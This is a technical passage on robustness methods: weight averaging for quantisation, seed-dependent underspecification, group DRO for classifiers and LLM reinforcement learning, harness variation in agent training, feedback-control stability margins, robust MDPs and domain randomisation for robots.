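*Weight averaging* passes that test. The developer keeps the learning rate constant instead of lowering it at the end of training, and averages the weights from several recent checkpoints. In the 160-million-weight experiment, lowering the rate gave a better model before rounding, but after rounding to 3 bits, averaging gave a lower loss than any of the lowered-rate versions. The best training setting therefore depended on the precision at which the model would run, which in designed experiments is called an interaction between the setting and the noise factor.

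The best kind of average depends on the precision too. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, describe a trade-off. Averaging smooths out random fluctuations in the weights, but it also brings back older weights that lack the latest progress. If checkpoint *d* (counting back from the newest, which is 0) has share *w*_*d* in the average, then:

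average age = Σ *d* · *w*_*d*

remaining noise = Σ *w*_*d*²

The experiments averaged ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. Weighting them equally gives an average age of 2,250 steps and keeps 10% of the variance of the fluctuations, assuming that they are independent. Giving newer checkpoints steadily more weight lowers the average age to 1,500 steps but keeps 12.7% of the variance. For a model with 125 million parameters, equal weighting worked better at 2 bits, while favoring newer checkpoints worked better at 4. In the researchers' simplified theory, the rounding term is proportional to 1/(2^*b* − 1)², where *b* is the number of bits, so it is 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4. Reducing the noise therefore matters more at 2 bits than keeping the latest progress.

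Some settings need no adjustment for precision. *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) looked for the best learning-rate schedule for small models trained with rounding from the start. The same schedule worked at 16, 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits, a different schedule was clearly better for models with 50 and 100 million weights across all ten random seeds, while no schedule stood out for smaller models. The paper recommends tuning the schedule once at 16 bits and reusing it for 8 and 6.

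Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues advise developers to measure quantisation error during routine tuning, before they commit to a large run. This takes little extra compute with post-training quantisation, because a developer can evaluate each trained model in several formats without retraining it. The evaluations should include long answers if users will ask for them. The studies of learning rates and averaging measured loss, perplexity and performance on standard benchmarks, so it isn't yet clear whether the settings that did best would also stop a quantised model from repeating the same reasoning.

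## Training across groups and conditions

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can score the same on a benchmark and still perform very differently under conditions the benchmark leaves out. Developers can test for these differences after training. They can also train for difficult conditions directly, by giving more weight to the examples a model handles worst or by varying the software around it during training.

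### Equal scores from different models

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, which normally comes from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues, calls this a key reason models fail in use. In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with a different random seed. On the usual test, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

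The differences can be far bigger in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

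Suppose that when two training sentences share all their words, the second nearly always follows from the first. A model can get these pairs right by working out who did what, or just by checking that the words match. Both rules give a low loss, so which one the model learns may depend on the random seed. The usual test misses this difference because it comes from the same source as the training data, and both rules score well on it. Telling the models apart requires a test on which the rules give different answers, such as the swapped sentences.

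Picking the model that scores highest on the usual test does little to ensure reliability when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models and found that their ranking on MNLI was only weakly related to their ranking on stress tests. Even within one source of data, the ranking can be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation data beat the average run on the test data by only 0.09%. Validation scores predicted test scores better for the larger BERT-large, whose fine-tuning was less stable. So the usual test can weed out runs that went wrong, but it may not reliably rank the rest.

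Training is not always so erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, and found that training was highly consistent apart from some outlier runs. But models that behave consistently on common material can still differ elsewhere. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured human-like cognitive biases. The bias scores varied somewhat more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher one.

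A developer who can train a model several times should test each version under the conditions expected in use, choose the one that does best, and check it on fresh examples. Many researchers use only one random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

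*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model for its worst group instead of its average. The developer first divides the training examples into groups, such as languages or camera angles. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups. No mixture can have a higher loss than the worst single group, so the goal is:

min over *w* of max over *g* of *L*_*g*(*w*)

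Here *w* stands for the model's weights and *L*_*g* for the average loss on group *g*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight of its own and repeat three steps:

1. Measure the loss on examples from the groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then divide by the total so that the weights add up to one.
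3. Update the model, with each group influencing the update in proportion to its weight.

Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The multipliers are 1.22, 1.49 and 2.72, and the new weights are about 0.225, 0.275 and 0.500. The third group now has half the influence on the update instead of a third. If the losses stayed the same, another step would raise its weight to 0.665. The weights stop changing once the model has improved enough on that group for the three losses to be equal. Gradual changes matter because an earlier method that switched to the worst group at each step was sometimes unstable. The extra calculation changes the running time by less than 5%.

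Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with misleading patterns. They made the first, Waterbirds, by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MNLI, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

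| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including those in the rare groups. Every group's loss was close to zero and every multiplier close to 1, so the method had nothing to correct. The networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups because they had memorised the training examples from those groups.

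The remedy is strong *regularisation*, which means preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping and a penalty on large weights both do this. Sagawa and colleagues had to make the penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and even then it helped only with the images. Neither regularisation nor group DRO works alone. Ordinary training with early stopping was only 6.7% accurate on the worst Waterbirds group, because a network that can't fit everything tends to fit the majority. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

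Small groups also need extra protection because the network memorises them more easily. Sagawa and colleagues add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. If *C* is 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. With a strong penalty on large weights, this adjustment raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

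### Objections to group weighting

Group DRO requires the developer to know the groups and label every training example by group, which is a serious limit when nobody has noticed the misleading pattern. Sagawa and colleagues reply that many important differences, such as those between kinds of patient, are known in advance, and that their method still worked fairly well when the groups were imperfect. The model doesn't need the labels once deployed. For many noise factors, labeling takes no extra work. For example, a developer who runs training examples through four tool interfaces already knows which example used which interface.

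Another objection is that simpler methods may do as well as group DRO if researchers tune them with equal care. One such method is rebalancing, which draws examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, searching over regularisation strengths and stopping times for each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for rebalancing and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Rebalancing thus achieved most of the gain on both datasets. On MNLI, however, it scored 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Rebalancing adjusts only for how rare a group is, and rare groups aren't always difficult.

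In theory, fixed group weights can also fail to select the model with the best worst-case loss. If three candidate models have losses on two groups of 0 and 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, and 1.0 and 0, the second has the best worst case. But for any fixed weights that sum to 1, the first or third model has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so the second is never selected. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and use an example like this one to show that they may not exist when it is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

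These results justify trying group DRO, but they come from its developers and from networks that are small by current standards. Practitioners should try rebalancing first and keep group DRO only if it does better than rebalancing on held-out data.

The method can also waste training on a group that can't improve. If the third group's loss of 1.0 came from wrong labels, it would stay high whatever the model learned. After ten steps with unchanged losses, that group would have 99.7% of the weight.

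### Worst-group training for language models

Developers usually finish a language model with *post-training*, which often includes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If only one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

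Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to this process without labels. They sort prompts into groups by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts, and re-sort them as the model improves. One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. Another keeps the weights equal but has the model write more answers where the training signal is noisier, without changing the average number per prompt. In theory, the best number of answers per prompt in each group is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. If the average is four answers and one of two equally large groups has nine times the variance of the other, the noisier group should get six answers per prompt and the other should get two.

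The experiments used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 maths problems. The chance of solving a problem within eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with GRPO, in relative terms. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 13% gain was a rise from 56.3% to 63.7%. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Average accuracy on GPQA's science questions rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points, which gives some evidence about performance on subjects absent from training. The gains on the AIME mathematics competition, 1.3 to 2.7 points, are harder to trust. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the evaluation seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small maths tests. Panaganti and colleagues average over eight answers per question, which reduces this noise but doesn't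 eliminate it.

The method's stated goal is to help the worst group, but the main results are averages. A smaller study on the MATH benchmark did measure the worst group's accuracy, which was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an existing form of group DRO, and 39.6% with the new one. Early in the main training runs, the first version gave extra weight to prompts that were easier than average for the dataset. The model learns nothing from prompts it never solves, so this weighting makes sense, but it makes the method closer to a curriculum than to protection for the worst case. The groups also reflect difficulty, so the experiments don't show whether the models would tolerate a change of wording or tools.

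### Agents trained with one set of tools

An agent's *harness*, or scaffold, also determines what information the model sees. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on simulated household tasks and then changed the tools. During training, an agent went to a drawer by calling the "Go" tool with the drawer as its "receptacle". A mild change renamed the tool to "NavigateTo" and the parameter to "destination". A larger change also merged the 13 tools into five, so the agent had to call "ReceptacleControl" and pass "navigate_to" as the action. The tool descriptions in the prompt always matched the new version, so the agent had the information it needed.

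The researchers trained agents under three harnesses. The sparse one described each tool in a line, the second also listed the tools that would work at each step, and the most informative one added full descriptions and stated what the agent was carrying. Under the sparse harness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model coped with the renaming but not with the merged tools. GRPO training made it worse at reading new instructions, and its success rate on tasks with the merged tools fell from 13.5% before training to 2.7% after.

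With a second training method, GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps, the sparse harness performed nearly as well as the others on the original tools. With the merged tools, the success rate fell by 47.8 points under the sparse harness but only by 17.3 under the most informative one, from 86.9% to 69.6%. The sparse-harness agent got the format wrong in 81.2% of its calls, often by inventing plausible tools such as "GoTo". The choice of harness therefore affects how well an agent handles changes in its tools, which a test on the original tools would hardly reveal.

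Adding the information after training was much less effective. With GRPO, the 7-billion-weight model scored 20.7 to 22.5 points higher when it had trained with the richer harness than when it got that harness only at test time. Kim and colleagues took the list of tools that will work from the simulator, which records the exact state of the house, and such a list may not be available in real use. The more informative harness also did better in a partial repeat on a simulated shopping site.

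### Agents trained with many harnesses

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the harness during training. They divided it into five components: the standing instructions, the tool interface, the feedback from the environment, the handling of earlier conversation, and the order of work. Three versions of each give 243 combinations. They picked 18 with an orthogonal array, the same kind of table that Taguchi used, so that every pair of versions from two different components appears exactly twice. Nine combinations would have been enough to include each pair once, but no balanced array that small exists for five components with three versions each. (The minimum is 1 + 5 × 2 = 11, and the number must be a multiple of nine.)

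The researchers ran each training task under two similar harnesses from the 18. They compared the resulting agents with others trained under one fixed harness, using two Qwen3 models and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO. They tested the agents on new tasks, first under 18 combinations absent from training and then in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The table shows the average success rates across three benchmarks, in per cent.

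| Model and method | New combinations, trained on one harness | New combinations, trained on 18 | Claude Code, trained on one harness | Claude Code, trained on 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 31.1 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4B, PPO | 35.1 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30B, GRPO | 39.1 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30B, PPO | 36.3 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

The Claude Code results are stronger evidence than the results on new combinations, because those combinations rearrange components that the agents had already encountered, while Claude Code was not built from them. Training on 18 harnesses gave better results in Claude Code in all twelve comparisons (three benchmarks for each row of the table), although one gain was only 0.08 points. Training on one harness left the agent slightly worse in Claude Code than the untrained model in two of the twelve.

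The scores average three evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much the results would differ if the model were trained again. The seed experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* showed that this difference can exceed the usual error bar. The consistent direction of Bai and colleagues' results is more convincing than any single gain.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained one agent on the ZeroClaw harness and another on ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The first agent improved by 3.3 points on OpenClaw and 4.6 on Codex, neither of which it had trained on. The second, which had trained on both, improved by 9.5 and 20.3 points. The second agent's gains are useful to someone who will deploy on those harnesses, but only the first agent's gains measure transfer to an unfamiliar harness.

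Bai and colleagues choose harnesses evenly and report averages, so an agent could still fail badly on one harness. Group DRO could treat each harness as a group, which would require no labelling. A harness so faulty that no agent can succeed would have to be left out, because group DRO could otherwise give it most of the weight.

How much to vary the harness in training depends on who controls it in deployment. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models. The developers fine-tuned them on 1.3 billion tokens of work from several outside harnesses, and say that this variety improved generalisation in internal tests. For reinforcement learning, they then used the same harness that their customers use. A company that publishes its weights for others to run has more reason to keep varying the harness until the end of training.

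## Feedback, stability margins and randomised simulators

The methods described so far settle a design before deployment, and it must then work in whatever conditions occur. Feedback instead corrects errors during use, but a correction that is too strong or too late makes the error grow.

### How much to correct

An electronic amplifier shows how feedback reduces sensitivity to changes in a component. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by *A* = 1,000, and a circuit subtracts a fraction β = 0.1 of the output from the input. The overall amplification is *A*/(1 + *A*β) = 1,000/101, or 9.90. If the amplifier ages and *A* falls by 50% to 500, the overall amplification falls by only about 1%, to 9.80. The designer gives up most of the amplification to achieve this.

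Strong feedback is riskier in a system that takes time to respond. Let *x*(*t*) be a machine's distance from its target at step *t*, and *u*(*t*) the control signal:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*)

Without control, the error grows by 20% a step. The motor's strength, *b*, is a noise factor that lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The controller applies a correction proportional to the error, *u* = −*kx*, and the designer chooses the gain *k*. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.2 − *bk*. The error shrinks if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, and it shrinks faster the closer the multiplier is to zero.

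A gain of 1.2 gives the best worst case. The factor that multiplies the error at each step then ranges from 0.36 with the weakest motor to −0.36 with the strongest, and raising or lowering the gain would make one of these extremes larger in magnitude. With a gain of 0.5, the factor ranges from 0.85 to 0.55. In the worst case, reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes five steps with a gain of 1.2 and 29 with a gain of 0.5.

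Now suppose that the sensor reports one step late, which the designer didn't model. The controller acts on *x*(*t* − 1), so:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) − *bkx*(*t* − 1)

Solutions of the form *z*ᵗ must satisfy *z*² − 1.2*z* + *bk* = 0. The error dies out only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size, which requires *bk* to be between 0.2 and 1. With a gain of 1.2 and a normal motor (*b* = 1), *bk* is 1.2 and the system is unstable. Starting from an error of 1, the machine swings to peaks of 1.2, −1.67, 2.26 and −2.96, because each correction is based on an error that has since changed. With a gain of 0.5, *bk* stays between 0.35 and 0.65, so the system is stable with every motor in the range.

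| Gain | Worst factor without delay | Worst factor with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

A designer who knew about the delay would choose a gain of 0.468, with a worst factor of 0.78, so 0.5 is close to ideal. But a designer using the worst-case criterion had no reason to choose 0.5, because the uncertainty set covered the motor and not the delay. The lower gain also leaves a larger error under a constant push. If something pushes a normal machine with no delay by one unit at every step, the error settles at 1 unit with a gain of 1.2 and at 3.3 units with a gain of 0.5.

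A *stability margin* measures how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. With the delay, a normal motor and a gain of 0.5, the loop has a gain margin of 2 because it could become twice as strong before *bk* reached 1.

### The small-gain theorem

Checking roots works only for a delay the designer has thought of. The small-gain theorem covers any error below a certain size, even if the designer has no formula for it. Zames (1966) gave an early version in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, where he looked for stability conditions that don't require a system to be linear or constant over time.

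KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010), a set of lecture slides, defines a system's gain as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where the size of a signal is the square root of its total energy. Under the small gain theorem, a feedback loop of two systems with gains *g*₁ and *g*₂ is stable if each system is stable alone and *g*₁*g*₂ is less than 1.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be outside disturbances, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the signals that enter the two systems. Each of these signals is an outside disturbance plus the other system's output, so:

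‖*e*₁‖ ≤ ‖*r*₁‖ + *g*₂‖*e*₂‖ and ‖*e*₂‖ ≤ ‖*r*₂‖ + *g*₁‖*e*₁‖

Substituting the second inequality into the first and collecting terms gives:

‖*e*₁‖ ≤ (‖*r*₁‖ + *g*₂‖*r*₂‖) / (1 − *g*₁*g*₂)

A finite disturbance therefore produces a finite signal. If the gains are 0.5 and 0.8, a disturbance shrinks to at most 40% of its size on each trip round the loop, and the trips add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67 times the original. (The last rearrangement assumes that ‖*e*₁‖ is finite, which a full proof has to establish first.)

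The delay in the earlier example can serve as the unknown part. With a normal motor and a gain of 0.5, the undelayed loop multiplies the error by 0.7, and the delay adds a disturbance of 0.5 × (*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)). The loop amplifies a constant disturbance the most, by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33. The disturbance from the delay is largest when *x* alternates between +1 and −1, which gives it a gain of 1. The product of these two gains is 3.33, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, although the system is stable.

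However, the two worst cases can't happen together. If *x* is constant, the delay has no effect, and if *x* alternates, the loop amplifies the disturbance by only 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59. Multiplying the two gains at each frequency separately gives a product of at most 0.59, which proves stability. The same calculation gives at most 0.84 for any motor in the range. With a gain of 1.2 and a normal motor, the product reaches 2.4, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

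The small-gain theorem can be very conservative because it uses only the size of signals, not their timing or sign. In an example from KTH, a system with a gain of 2 feeds an element that multiplies its input by between 0 and *K*. The theorem guarantees stability for *K* below 0.5, while the *circle criterion*, which uses more information about the system's response at each frequency, guarantees it for *K* below 4. If the element multiplies by a known constant, the loop is stable however large that constant is.

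### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate a controller that minimised a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If the controller could measure the full state of the system, this *linear-quadratic regulator* had guaranteed stability margins. For example, the control signal could fall to half its intended strength without causing instability. In practice, sensors are noisy and don't measure everything, so engineers added a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements and a model of the system, and called the combination LQG.

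Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain after adding the filter. The whole abstract reads "There are none."

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let *m* be the actual strength of the control signal relative to the model, so that *m* = 1 if the model is right. The filter always assumes that *m* is 1. The system becomes unstable if *m* exceeds 1 + 1/(*df*), where:

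*d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*)

Here *q* is the penalty on errors and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. If both are 1, a 5.6% increase in the control signal is enough to cause instability, and if both are 10,000, the figure falls to 0.01%. Engineers had often raised these two values because they believed that doing so made a controller less sensitive.

The controller in this example is optimal for its model but useless on a real machine. Similarly, the ordinary solution to PILOT4 was optimal only until the fourth digit of a coefficient changed. Many LQG controllers have good stability margins, but optimality doesn't guarantee them, so Doyle concluded that designers must test each controller. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which gives up some accuracy for robustness, much as noise-aware training does.

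### H-infinity and structured singular values

While LQG minimises an average over random disturbances, *H-infinity* methods minimise a worst case. For a stable linear system, the gain in the small-gain theorem equals the largest amplification at any frequency, which engineers call the H-infinity norm. An H-infinity design weights each frequency by its importance, then chooses the controller that minimises the peak amplification from disturbances to errors.

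Two quantities describe the trade-off. If *L* is the total amplification round the loop, *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) is the share of a disturbance that remains after correction, and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*) determines how strongly errors in the model feed back into the loop. Since *S* + *T* = 1, they can't both be small at the same frequency. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that a system with one input and one output performs acceptably throughout its uncertainty set if, at every frequency:

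|*W*₁*T*| + |*W*₂*S*| ≤ 1

*W*₁ is the possible error in the model at that frequency, and *W*₂ is how much the designer wants to suppress disturbances there. Models are usually least accurate at high frequencies, while the disturbances that matter are usually slow. A good controller therefore corrects slow errors strongly and fast ones weakly.

In one example, the model may be wrong by 5% for very slow signals and by about 100% at three cycles a second. The controller amplifies slow signals by a factor of about 20 and faster signals progressively less. For targets that move no faster than one cycle every six seconds, the tracking error stays below 7.6% of the signal for every system in the set.

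A system with several uncertain parts needs a finer measure than the peak, because the peak allows for errors that can't occur. The *structured singular value*, written μ, considers only errors with the right structure. Let the matrix *M* describe how the uncertain parts influence each other through the rest of the system, and let Δ contain their errors. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as:

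μ(*M*) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which det(*I* − *M*Δ) = 0)

When the determinant is zero, signals can circulate in the loop without outside input. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, no permitted error of size 1 or less can destabilise the system.

Suppose *M* has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), so the second part strongly affects the first, but the first does not affect the second. If each part can have only its own error, the determinant is (1 − 0.5δ₁)(1 − 0.5δ₂). It reaches zero only when one error reaches 2, so μ is 0.5. An unstructured analysis also allows a fictitious error that carries signals from the first part back to the second, and an error of about 0.1 is then enough to cause instability. The unstructured analysis would make the system look about 20 times as fragile as it is.

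Nobody has a general method for calculating μ exactly, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds. Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder still. In 1993, Packard and Doyle knew of no way to turn it into a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. Engineers still use the method. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), a workshop lecture, applies it to systems with several control loops and to lightly damped vibrations.

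These guarantees depend on the designer's estimate of how wrong the model can be at each frequency. An unmodelled delay will not cause instability if it fits within that estimate, but a longer one still can.

### Worst-case planning over many steps

Many AI systems choose among distinct actions instead of adjusting a continuous signal. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model for this. In each state *s*, the system chooses an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′). A discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less.

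A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the known probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. The value *V* of a state is the total discounted reward that the best choices can guarantee, and it satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′) }

Suppose a robot can work fast, for 10 points a step, or slowly, for 7. It earns nothing after it breaks, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer estimates that the robot breaks on 5% of fast steps and 2% of slow ones, but the true rates could be as high as 20% and 5%. If the robot always works at the same speed and breaks with probability *p* on each step, its value is its reward per step divided by 1 − 0.9(1 − *p*).

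| Way of working | Value at the estimated risk | Value at the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 69.0 | 35.7 |
| Slow | 59.3 | 48.3 |

Robust planning chooses slow work where ordinary planning would choose fast work. The robust equation can be solved by starting with any values, applying the right-hand side to get new ones and repeating. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge.

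The equation is often too cautious because it lets the least favourable probabilities change from one state to the next. For instance, a slippery floor makes braking dangerous, while a rough one makes it hard to push a box. Robust planning may assume a slippery floor whenever the robot brakes and a rough one whenever it pushes, but a real floor has the same friction for both. A robot that remembered how its last few movements went could work out which kind of floor it was on.

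### Training in a randomised simulator

*Domain randomisation* keeps the physical conditions constant for a whole attempt, so a policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) can learn to recognise them. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw values for the mass, friction, delay and other parameters of a simulator from chosen ranges.
2. Run one attempt at the task, called an episode, without telling the policy these values.
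3. Use the result to improve the policy.
4. Draw new values for the next episode.

Training in randomised simulators maximises average performance over the sampled conditions rather than worst-case performance, so the choice of parameter ranges affects how much a rare condition counts. It also requires a simulator with parameters that a designer can change, such as mass, and learned simulators usually lack these.

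Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used only simulation to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm. They randomised 95 parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the time between actions varied randomly to imitate delays in the real controller.

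| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that randomisation helped. The advantage of memory over a short history is less certain, since it rests on 25 successes out of 28 against 14 out of 20. The policy with memory also succeeded in 91% of trials when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps under the puck.

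They then trained policies with memory while leaving out one kind of randomisation at a time:

| Left out of the randomisation | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The two largest losses came from timing and sensor noise, which affect the feedback loop directly, rather than from mass or friction. This agrees with the delay example, where a controller tolerated a motor 30% weaker or stronger than normal but not a sensor that was one step late. The order within the table is less reliable because there were few trials. The 25% figure, for instance, is three successes out of 12.

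Delay was also a central problem in *Sim-to-Real*, in which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop. In the standard simulator, the walking controller received the result of each motor command instantly, but on the real robot it typically received it 15 to 19 milliseconds later. Policies that were stable in simulation often oscillated on the robot and then failed.

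The researchers first made the simulator more accurate by taking a robot apart to weigh and measure it, building a better model of its motors, and adding the measured delay. Then they randomised the parameters around the measured values, with delays from 0 to 40 milliseconds, and pushed the simulated robot at random. Policies failed on the real robot if they were trained in the original simulator with random pushes alone, or if the simulator lacked either the delay or the better motor model.

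Randomisation made the policies more cautious. Across simulated test conditions, the randomised policies scored lower on average and their scores varied less, but they did better on the real robot. One possible reason is that the simulated tests changed one parameter at a time, while the real robot differed from the simulator in many ways at once. Tan and colleagues recommend using randomisation only when necessary.

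Policies that received the motor angles as well as the body's tilt and rotation speed did better in simulation, but worse on the real robot, than policies without the motor angles. With randomised training and only the four readings of tilt and rotation speed, the robot kept its balance in all nine test runs.

### When randomisation is unnecessary

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained another four-legged robot, Laikago, without randomising its physical parameters. The policies worked on the real robot without further adjustment, although an earlier project with the same model of robot had needed both randomisation and adjustment on the hardware.

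In simulation, the unrandomised policies already tolerated larger errors than were likely on the real robot, so randomisation had little left to fix. They could tolerate delays of up to 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was under 4. The trotting policies could carry 9 extra kilograms, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5%. On the real robot, the trotting policy failed at about the same delay and load as in simulation, but the pacing policy could carry only 8 extra kilograms, compared with 20 in simulation. The team tested only one policy for each gait to protect the hardware.

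Two other choices mattered more than randomisation. The first was the gain of the joint controllers, which push each joint towards its target angle in proportion to the error, like the controller in the delay example. The policies worked on the robot with a gain of 40. At 160, the legs moved stiffly and reacted badly when a foot landed earlier or later than expected, and the policies failed with or without randomisation. The second choice was to include an estimate of the body's speed. Without it, the robot often fell sideways, and randomisation didn't help.

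Randomisation also had drawbacks. Trotting policies trained with it reached 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 without it. In pacing policies that lacked the speed estimate, randomisation raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but cut the tolerable extra load from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters.

Delay was the only parameter that it clearly helped to randomise. Training with delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised the longest delay the policies could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Laikago didn't need this extra tolerance, but Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds is close to the limit for Laikago's unrandomised policies. The robots differ too much for an exact comparison, but delay may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

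In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) found randomisation essential when training policies with memory for Cassie, a two-legged robot. All ten policies trained with randomisation walked for more than 40 seconds on the real robot, compared with only two of the ten trained without it. The ten trained without it had scored much higher in simulation than policies without memory, but on the robot they lasted no longer (11.7 seconds on average, compared with 12.3). The researchers conclude that memory lets a policy learn the quirks of the simulator as well as the task.

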